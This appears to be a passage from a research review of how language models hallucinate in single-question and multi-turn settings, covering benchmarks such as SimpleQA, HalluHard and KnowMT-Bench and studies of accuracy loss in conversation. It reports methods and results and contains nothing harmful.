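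Small talk was harder for most models. A message about a new character's family sounds much like one about the previous character's family, while a question about turtle eggs is clearly different from one about an empire. Adding a phrase such as "switching gears" before the pivot helped small models notice the change more than it helped them act on it. Every model's pivot score rose, and Llama 3.1's rose most, from 54.8 to 77.4 on the small talk. But its over-carry rate there fell only from 94.5% to 92.7%, and Gemma 3's over-carry rate rose on TopiOCQA.

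Pivots were harder to detect later in a conversation. Sinha and colleagues put a single pivot anywhere from the second to the twentieth user message, and most models' pivot scores fell as it came later. The fall was steeper for models that don't reason first than for those that do. Part of it may come from how F1 is calculated. A model that finds every pivot but mislabels 5% of ordinary messages would have a pivot F1 of about 91 with four ordinary messages per conversation, and about 67 with 20. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also report that GPT-4o found a smaller share of the later pivots.

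The study has other limits. Its pivots are abrupt because the second conversation starts with no link to the first, whereas a real user might mention the old subject while moving on. The study counts TopiOCQA's own drifts, such as the move from the Byzantine Empire to Sultan Mehmed, as refinements. No conversation returns to an earlier subject after the jump. The prompts also included an instruction to look for changes of subject, which ordinary chats lack. The ten models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

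Sinha and colleagues also did not grade the models' answers. A model that lists an old message as relevant may still answer the new question correctly, particularly when the question makes sense on its own, like the one about turtle eggs. The over-carry rate therefore doesn't measure how often old material leads to a false statement.

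## How do current models do on short-answer tests and on multi-turn ones?

When leading models can search the web, they correctly answer almost every question in SimpleQA, a widely used short-answer test. They do much worse in conversations about specialised subjects. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a SimpleQA score of 95.1% for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, when it could search and reason before answering. In the paper's own test of three-turn conversations, the newer GPT-5.2 could also search and reason, but its average hallucination rate was 38.2%. How much of that gap comes from the conversation format depends on what each test asks and how it marks the answers.

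### Questions with one right answer

Wei and colleagues wanted questions that the models of 2024 would find hard. Their question writers, whom they call AI trainers, worked like this:

1. A trainer wrote a question whose answer would not change over time, and linked to a web page that supported the answer.
2. The trainer read the answers of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4. If none of them was wrong, the trainer had to write a different question.
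3. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites.

This produced 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. To estimate how many were faulty, the researchers had a third trainer answer 1,000 of them. The marking program rejected 56 answers. The researchers found that 15 of these were correct and 13 were the trainer's mistakes. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions. For example, reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve. The researchers therefore estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty.

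A language model marks each answer by comparing it with the accepted one. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst:

| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The reply contains the accepted answer and nothing that contradicts it | Weghorst, with the minutes of his goals |
| Incorrect | The reply contradicts the accepted answer, even tentatively | Weghorst, and perhaps Virgil van Dijk too |
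| Not attempted | The reply doesn't fully give the answer but doesn't contradict it | "I don't know the answer to that question" |

Wei and colleagues read 300 answers that a program had graded and disagreed with it on only two. Unlike exact match, such a program can accept both "armoured" and "armored".

The main score combines the share of all questions that a model got right with the share it got right among those it attempted. The combination simplifies to

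F-score = 2 × correct answers ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

GPT-4o attempted 99.0% of the questions and got 38.2% of all the questions right, for a score of 38.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65.0% and got 28.9% of all the questions right, for a score of 35.0. The scores are close because Claude gave fewer wrong answers, 36.1% compared with 60.8%.

Like F1@K, the score for long replies, this formula rewards guessing. GPT-4o would raise its score by making any guess with a better than 19% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest deducting points for wrong answers instead.

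### Knowing less or declining more

SimpleQA's questions are less varied than their number suggests. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found in *SimpleQA Verified* that 119 of them asked when a Colombian municipality was founded. They cut the set to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates, questions that shared a source, and questions with sources from publishers that restrict how AI companies use their pages. They also balanced the topics and replaced exact figures with ranges. Before that change, a model that put the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 at 2,111,532 had been marked wrong because the accepted figure was 2,111,578.

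At one stage, Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 questions for conflicting sources and dropped 145 of them, or 12%, much higher than the 3% that Wei and colleagues had estimated. This is probably partly because the earlier steps had favoured questions that three leading models all got wrong, and a question can look hard when its answer key is wrong.

That preference may also have affected the comparison between companies. The three models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o and two later Claude models scored significantly lower on the new set than on the old one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, made by the company that built the new set, scored about the same on both and came first.

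These are some of the results without search:

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Attempted | Correct, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 98.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 94.6% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 97.0% | 35.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 35.5% | 54.1% |

Claude Opus 4 showed about a third as much knowledge as Gemini 2.5 Pro by the measure in the first column, but was about as reliable by the measure in the last. It declined nearly two in three questions, and these figures don't show how many of those it would have answered correctly.

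In August 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that runs the SimpleQA Verified test itself, began discouraging models from declining questions. It added an instruction that calls the test a guessing game and says there is no penalty for being wrong. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 had previously declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Among the models the group tested again with the instruction, the average share of questions declined fell from 15% to under 1%.

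The new scores allow a fairer comparison of what models can recall, but they no longer measure whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. Epoch AI has withdrawn the scores from before the change, which can't be compared with the new ones. One short instruction had a large effect, which fits Moon's finding that a single line about the answer format changed how often small models abstained.

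### How far scores have risen

Accuracy without search has improved quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools got nearly every question right, and recommend using the test only to measure knowledge held in memory. On the original SimpleQA, GPT-5 scored 95.1% with search. If 3% of the accepted answers are faulty, a perfect model might be expected to score 97%, only about two points higher.

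A harder test covers professional subjects. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Models answer without tools. Their employer, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, publishes two measures beside plain accuracy:

net score = percentage correct − percentage incorrect

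hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ all answers that were not correct

The second formula includes partial answers and refusals in its denominator. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one. This is the penalty for a 50% confidence threshold in the scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported soon afterwards that only four of 40 models had a positive score and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13. The top models have since improved so much that Artificial Analysis has replaced many of the questions. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a new version with 3,000 questions, without the ones that had become too easy and the 600 that were already public.

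Most models score lower on the new version, but Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Artificial Analysis has published some of the new questions, and models do almost equally well on the public and private ones, so there is little sign that they have memorised the answers.

Fable 5.2's two scores imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong and declined or only partly answered another 9%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, would therefore be about 57%.

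Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest hallucination rate listed, 4%. Neither is in the top three for net score, where third place scored 64. At that hallucination rate, a net score of 64 or less means they can't have answered more than about two thirds of the questions correctly. Out of 100 specialist questions, Fable 5.2 would get about 79 right and 12 wrong, while Gemini 4, if it got 65 right, would get only one or two wrong.

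A low hallucination rate alone is weak evidence that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. A model that small can't know much, so it probably declines most of the questions.

Developers also report on factuality, though not always using short-answer tests. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* calls GPT-6 Astra, the largest model in that series, state of the art in factuality. The chapter on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) looks at cases that users had flagged. These cases are closer to ordinary use than a list of questions, but they over-represent mistakes that users can notice.

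### Three turns, with a source for every claim

HalluHard tests whether a model's claims have support in the sources it cites. It has 950 opening questions in four fields:

| Field | Questions | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 250 | An existing set of legal questions, plus 50 that a language model wrote in the style of old Californian bar exams |
| Research | 250 | Summaries of scientific papers published up to 2023, half of them with more than 1,000 citations and half with 5 to 30 |
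| Medical guidelines | 250 | Published guidelines, such as those from NICE, the body that issues them in England |
| Coding | 200 | Requests for help with Python, R, Scala and Elixir |

One research question asks how survival analysis handles incomplete observations, and a coding question asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular task. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

The model receives an opening question and an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. A second language model, playing the user, reads the reply and writes a follow-up question, then does this once more after the next reply. Each conversation has three questions and three replies. The model sees its own earlier replies rather than replies written by a human.

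For the first three fields, an automatic judge checks the replies claim by claim:

1. A language model picks out the claims that come with a citation, and the program takes five of them from each reply.
2. Another step searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. The program downloads the full text of the most promising pages, including PDFs, and keeps the passages most relevant to the claim.
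4. A language model decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it fully supports the claim.

A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either part of the last step. A model's reply that it would need to check counts as an abstention. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail.

Coding replies rarely include citations, and a function used in one part of a reply may be defined in another, so a language model with web search checks each reply as a whole. A reply fails if it contains even one nonexistent package, wrong installation command or invented function. To save money, Fan and colleagues ran only 100 conversations per model in each of the other three fields, which still produced up to 1,500 claims per field.

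They argue that taking the same number of claims from every reply makes the comparison between short and long replies fair. This stops wordy models from dominating the results, but a model could still lower its error rate by making only safe claims.

### How far to trust the judge

Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions, which took them about ten hours each. Fan and colleagues then compared their own judge, SAFE and a search tool from OpenAI with the labels on which the students had agreed:

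| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source exists | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI's search tool with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge leads OpenAI's tool on the second question by about four claims, which could be chance. Its lead over SAFE is easier to explain, because SAFE uses only the short extracts that a search engine returns. In half of the cases where SAFE was wrong and the judge was right, those extracts left out the evidence. In a separate check of 100 claims about legal cases, a human agreed with the judge on 94% of the references and 86% of the content.

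Many of the remaining disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one real paper because the model had given its last page as 644 instead of 645. In another case, a model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on guiding students through difficulty and added sample questions for a physics class. The judge failed the claim because the sample questions were not in the book, while OpenAI's tool passed it as a fair paraphrase. The judge was also sometimes too lenient, so the errors partly cancel out. The rates are good enough to compare models that differ by ten points or more, but a difference of two or three points means little.

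### What the rates show

These are the hallucination rates for some of the models, averaged over the three turns:

| Model | Average | Coding | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
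| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 31.7% | 46.0% | 85.9% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |

The average mixes two units, since the coding column counts whole replies and the others count claims. Excluding coding, search lowered Claude's rate from about 71% to 31%, and GPT-5.2's from 61% to 46%. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Claude's on coding rose slightly with search, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance.

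Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Letting a model reason first usually helped too, but adding more reasoning did not always help further. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more write longer replies with more claims, so they have more chances to be wrong.

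The models in the table date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. The same companies' newer models score much higher on AA-Omniscience, so they would probably hallucinate less on HalluHard.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

A citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim is harder to detect than an invented reference, because the reader has to open the paper and find the relevant passage instead of just checking that it exists. In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model claimed that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge and cited the SimpleQA paper, but according to that paper, the answers to the questions must not change over time.

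The study reports the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. The judge automatically counts a claim as unsupported if its reference is wrong, so subtracting one rate from the other gives the share of claims with a real reference that doesn't support them:

| Model | Wrong reference | Real reference, claim unsupported | Unsupported, among claims with a real reference |
|---|---|---|---|
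| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 45.7% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and search | 6.4% | 45.2% | 48% |

Search removed most of the wrong references for both models, but it did much less to make GPT-5.2 describe its sources correctly. Even with search, nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims with a real reference went beyond what was in the source.

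Fan and colleagues give two explanations. First, many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so they had to rely on a summary or on memory. Second, the models chose different sources. Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often found research papers. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read. That is a sensible strategy for a chatbot, but it does not prove that Claude reads difficult papers more accurately.

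### From the first turn to the third

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes, because the same wrong citation often reappeared later in a conversation. On the research questions, models repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from their first reply, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of 166, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

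These numbers show that models carry errors forward, but the numbers look too small to explain the whole rise, at least for Claude. The count would miss cases where a model builds on a false statement without citing the same source again.

Another possible cause is that the later questions were harder. In legal conversations, the simulated user had instructions to be specific and to focus on precedents, cases or principles. A model can use general rules to answer a first question about whether testimony is admissible, but it needs to know a particular case and its details to answer a follow-up about the leading precedent.

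In coding, by contrast, narrower questions seem to have lowered the hallucination rate. A conversation might begin with a request to build something and end with a request to fix one function, which leaves less room to invent a package. If the content of the follow-ups can lower the rate in one field, it can raise the rate in another, and HalluHard cannot separate this from the effect of the conversation.

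### Obscure facts and invented ones

Fan and colleagues also asked the models 350 short questions to see when they admit ignorance. Some were about things that don't exist, such as a painting called "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". Others were about real but little-known things, including works by minor artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The art and research questions used the same templates for real and nonexistent items, such as asking who wrote a paper or what medium an artist used.

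The models abstained much more often on these short questions than in the long conversations. They also abstained more often on invented items than on obscure ones, which they more often got wrong. The researchers suggest that an obscure title appears in the training data just enough for a model to recognise it and guess, while an invented title doesn't appear at all. A guess about something real also has some chance of being right, which gives the model the incentive to bluff that Kalai and colleagues describe.

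A weakness of the comparison is that declining is the only right response to a question about an invented paper, while a question about a real one can have an answer that the model doesn't remember. Some questions also asked for details that few people would know by heart, such as a paper's DOI, the string of characters that identifies it online.

GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with reasoning than without, especially on obscure items, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend. Developers therefore can't assume that reasoning will make a model more likely to abstain.

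### Why the gap is not a measure of conversation

Conversation alone doesn't explain why a model gets 5% of SimpleQA wrong but fails on 38% of HalluHard. The tests differ in at least four other ways.

Scores on both kinds of test vary with the subject. Every SimpleQA question has an answer that two trainers found on the web, so a model with a search tool can usually find it too. HalluHard's questions concern details that often appear only in the full text of a paper or a court judgment. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 44.8% on HalluHard's legal cases and 84.0% on its research questions, although both used three-turn conversations, the same instruction to cite sources and the same kind of judge. Among short-answer tests, Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of SimpleQA Verified correctly but, according to an earlier Artificial Analysis page, only 56% of the first version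 of AA-Omniscience.

A short-answer test checks one fact per reply, while a HalluHard reply is longer and contains many claims, most of them chosen by the model, including details nobody asked for. For example, one answer on SimpleQA Verified correctly named Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam in early 1949, then added that he served until May 1950. Haas and colleagues told their grader to ignore such additions unless they contradict the accepted answer, whereas HalluHard's judge could have picked out the date as a separate claim and checked it.

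If a model names the right governor but cites the wrong book, SimpleQA marks the answer correct and HalluHard counts a hallucination. Some claims that failed in HalluHard were therefore probably true, as the mistake over page 644 suggests. A wrong citation still matters to a lawyer who has to cite the case, but it doesn't show that the model didn't know the fact.

SimpleQA's grader compares the reply with an accepted answer. HalluHard's judge has to find the evidence itself, and it fails a claim that the source supports only in part. A refusal lowers a model's accuracy on SimpleQA but doesn't count as a hallucination on HalluHard.

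The first replies in HalluHard are the most direct evidence that conversation is not the main cause of wrong answers. Before any follow-up question, each model that Fan and colleagues examined gave between 152 and 433 wrong references on the research questions. To isolate the effect of the conversation, researchers have to ask the same question with and without earlier turns and mark both answers by the same rule.

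## Does the conversation itself make answers less accurate?

In a paired test, a model gets the same question twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation, so the question's difficulty can't explain a gap between the two scores. In HalluHard, by contrast, error rates might rise over three turns because the later questions are harder.

How much accuracy a model loses in conversation depends largely on whether the final question makes sense alone. If it does, the model could ignore the earlier turns and answer as it would have without them, so any loss must come from those turns interfering. If the user has spread the details over several messages, the model also has to combine them, and the loss is usually much larger.

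### A factual question after a lead-in

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a paired test of factual answers in medicine, finance and law. Its 801 questions include 201 medical ones from an existing collection, 300 legal ones, mostly about financial regulation, and 300 that graduate students wrote about financial topics people had been searching for on Google. Each question has a reference answer of about 75 words. The researchers split these answers into 4,467 facts in total, and a good reply must contain the facts for its question.

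One question is which two documents a person needs to tax a vehicle in Northern Ireland but not in the rest of the UK. The reference answer is a paper insurance certificate or cover note, and an original MOT (roadworthiness test) certificate or proof of a temporary exemption. In the conversation, the user first asks how UK vehicle taxation has changed over the past century, then what the current policies are, and then asks the Northern Ireland question in the same words.

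The conversations have two to five questions. A language model drafted most of the lead-in questions, and people rewrote them so that the conversation flowed and no question repeated another. The tested model answers every question, so its own earlier replies are in the dialogue history when it reaches the last one, and only that last answer is scored.

To mark it, one language model splits the answer into statements, and another compares these with the reference answer. The reference may support a statement, contradict it or do neither. For each answer,

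factual precision = supported statements ÷ all statements in the answer

factual recall = required facts the answer covers ÷ all required facts

Factual F1 combines factual precision and recall, as unigram F1 does for words. Hallucination F1 combines the share of the answer's statements that contradict the reference with the share of required facts that the answer contradicts, so lower is better. On 1,687 comparisons, the automatic labels matched the majority view of three human annotators with an F1 of 83.6%.

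These are the results for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Factual F1, asked alone | Factual F1, in conversation | Hallucination F1, asked alone | Hallucination F1, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.0 | 28.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2 | 27.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 | 19.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion parameters | 24.3 | 20.3 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 24.1 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
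| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 | 22.1 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18.4 | 18.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

Factual F1 fell for 12 of the 13 models, and nine of the drops were statistically significant. Hallucination F1 rose for 11 models, but only three of the increases were significant. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best factual scores, lost less than a point of factual F1, which could be due to chance.

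Every statement that the reference answer doesn't mention lowers precision, even if it is true, and the models could write far more than the reference's 75 words, so the low scores don't mean that most of what they wrote was false. The same rule explains most of the drop in scores in conversation. DeepSeek-V3 covered 49.0% of the required facts when the question was asked alone and 48.9% in conversation, but the share of its statements that the reference supported fell from 21.0% to 15.8%. The share that contradicted the reference was almost unchanged, at 3.9% and 4.0%. Eight of the 13 models covered more of the required facts in conversation than alone. The clearest effect of the conversation was therefore that models padded their answers. DeepSeek-V3 used 339 tokens for each correct fact alone and 444 in conversation.

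Other choices affected the score more than the conversation did. When Chen and colleagues switched to GPT-4o as the judging model, GPT-4o's own factual F1 for questions asked alone rose from 29.0 to 38.1. Retrieval had an even larger effect. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 scored 19.9 alone and 17.7 in conversation, a drop of about two points. Retrieved passages raised both scores by more than 20 points, to 40.8 alone and 41.0 in conversation when the system searched before every reply. The search was unusually easy because the collection held only the reference documents for the test's own questions.

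### What in the history does the damage?

The length of the conversation has little effect on accuracy. When the researchers limited how much of the history the 7-billion-parameter Qwen could see, they found that a longer history made its answers wordier but lowered factual F1 only slightly, with no clear trend in hallucinations.

The accuracy of the earlier replies matters more. For 100 of the finance questions, annotators wrote correct answers to the lead-in questions, with evidence for each, and replaced the model's own replies with them. Qwen then answered the final question better than it did in an ordinary conversation or when asked the question alone. Accurate replies on a related subject probably help in a similar way to retrieved passages.

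To test the opposite case, the researchers planted faults. They took 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well alone, with a factual F1 of at least 60 and no hallucinations, and changed only the turn before the final question. In the vehicle-tax conversation, the three kinds of fault might look like this:

| Planted in the previous turn | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text, which is true but unrelated | A correct account of how a pension works |
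| Irrelevant error, which is false and unrelated | A wrong date for the founding of a bank |
| Relevant error, which is false and on the subject | A claim that Northern Ireland has no MOT test |

Factual F1 fell further with each row down the table, and hallucinations rose. Relevant errors had by far the largest effect. The researchers picked questions on which GPT-4o had made no errors, so its hallucination score could only stay at zero or rise, and some of the increase may come from this selection. But the selection can't explain why some kinds of fault did more harm than others.

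In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues merged the earlier questions, the model's replies and the final question into one long prompt and had the model answer again. Its factual F1 was the highest of the three conditions, above even the score for the question asked alone, and it used fewer words per correct fact, but it also hallucinated more. The merged prompt contained the same text as the conversation, including any mistakes the model had made, so that text alone can't explain the lower factual F1 in conversation.

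Chen and colleagues suggest that the format of a conversation makes models more cautious and wordier. Alternatively, a model may treat text inside a single prompt like a passage supplied by a search, and so repeat more of it, both right and wrong. When GPT-4o had to continue from the replies of the much weaker Qwen model, it similarly covered the facts better but hallucinated much more. Whichever explanation is right, a developer who merges the history into a single prompt to raise factual scores should check the error rate separately.

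### When the question arrives in pieces

Models lose much more accuracy when the question is spread over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six tasks: writing code, querying a database, calling software tools, solving school mathematics problems, describing a table and summarising documents. These tasks mostly do not test factual recall, because the user or the supplied material provides everything the model needs.

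In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while two melt every 15 minutes, and the model being tested has to work out how long he will take to have 60. In the conversational version, the user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and reveals the other details one message at a time. A language model plays the user and chooses the detail that fits best next. As a control, the researchers also put all the pieces into one message as a list. They ran every version of every task ten times per model, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

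When given the pieces as a list, models kept 95.1% of their score on the original wording, so splitting the problem did little harm. With one piece per message, performance fell by 39% on average. This is a relative fall, so a model that scored 90 on the original tasks would score about 55. A caption in the paper gives 35%, but 39% is better supported. It appears in the abstract and the results, and it matches the average of the published results for the 15 models. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), which cites the 2026 conference version, also uses 39%.

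The models also became less consistent. Performance in the best of the ten runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled. A model could often solve a task in conversation and then fail it on the next attempt.

In an extra experiment by Laban and colleagues, closer in design to KnowMT-Bench, the user restated every detail in a final message. Across four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 without this reminder, 76.6 with it, and 90.9 when the list of details was the only message. The reminder gave the model a complete question, so the remaining 14-point gap comes from the conversation before it. GPT-4o lost much less on KnowMT-Bench. One likely reason is that when a user asks about Jay without giving any numbers, the model may guess, and the guess stays in the history, whereas it can answer the lead-in questions in KnowMT-Bench without guessing.

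Newer models still have the problem. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, took 414 of the code, database, tool and mathematics tasks and tried to separate the cost of receiving details piecemeal from the cost of extra talk. In one version, the user interrupts the task with two clarifying questions that change nothing. In two others, the user proposes a change, such as buying two bags instead of four, and then either accepts or rejects it. The averages cover eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna:

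| How the user presents the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Details spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with two clarifying questions | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

Piecemeal delivery lowered accuracy by 36.3 percentage points, and the harmless clarification lowered it by another 4.4. The second figure is the better guide to KnowMT-Bench, where the final question also doesn't depend on the earlier conversation. The effect of extra conversation grew with repetition. For four of the models, four rounds of clarification lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and four rounds of proposing and rejecting changes lowered it by 20.8.

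The 36.3 points may overstate how badly the models did. Five of the eight, including Claude Sonnet 5 and a much smaller Gemma model, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks in conversation. Models of such different strength would seldom score almost the same by chance, so the tasks or the simulated conversations probably limit how well any model can score. Some models had almost no trouble with code. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 99% of the code tasks either way, although its score fell to 68% after the clarifying questions.

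Models show a similar drop in accuracy on questions about images when they need the conversation history. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) compared questions asked directly with questions whose wording or picture the model had to find in earlier turns. Across 13 models, median accuracy on questions with free-form answers fell from 93.7% to 72.3%.

### Does the model rely on its own errors?

Researchers have proposed several explanations for these losses, the most direct being that a model treats its earlier replies as established and builds on them. Planting a relevant error in KnowMT-Bench tests part of this explanation, but it shows only that errors reduce accuracy when they are present. To measure how much a model's own replies reduce accuracy in practice, researchers have to remove those replies and leave everything else in place.

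In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) used 48 of the mathematics problems from Laban and colleagues. At each turn, the model saw all the user's messages so far, with or without its own earlier replies.

| Model | Solved, with its own replies | Solved, without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

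Removing the model's earlier replies made a significant difference for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, but not for Llama. It also shortens the input and moves the user's messages closer together, so Şenol doesn't attribute the whole effect to what the replies contained. Not all of the harm came from repeated mistakes. Mistral often kept asking for more information after the user had supplied the last detail, apparently continuing the pattern of its earlier replies.

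The result holds outside mathematics. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos. Deleting the models' earlier replies improved accuracy for all six, by 2.4 to 12.1 points. Those replies accounted for only part of the accuracy gap between a conversation and a single message.

Şenol's other experiment ran for 100 turns. The user reported events, such as a delivery of 40 crates to a warehouse, and after each one asked about the current state. When three models could see the whole history, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after the twentieth. When a program replaced the history with a short, correct summary of the current state, their accuracy was 65% to 71% over turns 21 to 100.

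The summary shortened the input, removed the model's replies and supplied the right state all at once, so the experiment shows that the loss is avoidable but not what causes it. The tasks also require keeping track of state rather than recalling facts, and the models were not among the strongest available. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, its repeated replies to the same message became more alike, so monitoring a chatbot by checking whether it agrees with itself may miss this kind of failure.

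### Distraction and misread intent

Extra text may also distract a model and make its answers less accurate, though the evidence for this is modest. In Chen, Chen and colleagues' test, clarifying questions that didn't change the task lowered scores by 4.4 points on average. True but irrelevant text also lowered GPT-4o's factual score in KnowMT-Bench, though by less than errors did. However, length had little effect on factual F1 in that benchmark, and the merged prompt raised F1 with the same amount of text. For factual questions, distraction therefore probably explains why answers get wordier better than it explains why they get things wrong.

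Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the main problem is misread intent. On this view, models can still solve the task but misunderstand what the user wants. They split the chance of a given reply into two parts:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

A model's chance of success in a conversation depends on both whether it understands the request and whether it can then do the task. If it solves a task 90% of the time when it understands the request, but understands it only 60% of the time, it succeeds in 54% of conversations, assuming it always fails when it misunderstands. When a message is vague, a model assumes the user wants what a typical user would want. If the user doesn't comment on its last guess, the model may take that as approval.

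Liu and colleagues argue that a larger model can't solve this, because a vague message lacks the necessary information. Their evidence is that strong and weak models in Laban and colleagues' test lost about the same proportion of their scores. They put this loss at about 60%, but that is roughly the share the models kept. More importantly, the user has stated every detail by the last message, and the same models do well when given the same details as a list. Missing information can explain a bad guess in the middle of a conversation, but not why the model fails to correct it.

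Liu and colleagues propose a remedy in which one language model rewrites the conversation as a single complete instruction, using guidelines drawn from past failures, and another model carries it out. This recovered much of the lost performance. But it doesn't settle the matter either, because the model doing the task no longer sees its own earlier replies. The gain could come from a clearer statement of the user's intent or from the removal of old mistakes.

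Changes that users proposed and then rejected give better evidence that models misread intent. When a model solved a task in an uninterrupted conversation but failed it after a rejected change, the wrong answer contained the rejected detail 59.6% of the time. The model had evidently taken account of the proposal but not its withdrawal. This mistake doesn't require several turns, since putting the task, the proposal and the rejection into one message lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%.

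These findings don't transfer easily to factual questions. The last question in a KnowMT-Bench conversation is complete, so there is little room to misread what the user is asking. The best-supported cause of false answers there is the model's own relevant errors earlier in the conversation. Misreading would matter more when a user builds up a factual question gradually, for instance by asking about a footballer, then adding that he was French, then that he played in the 1990s. None of these experiments tests that case with facts the model has to recall.

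### Training the gap away

If a model can do a task in one message but not in several, it already has the ability, and its own behaviour in the easier case can serve as the example to learn from. Chen, Wu and Leskovec turn this into a training method. It uses self-distillation, which means training a model to match the output of another copy of itself:

1. The researchers train the model on conversations in which the right early reply is to wait or to ask for a missing detail.
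2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives all the details in one message and writes an answer.
3. The copy in training, the student, receives the details one message at a time and writes its own replies along the way.
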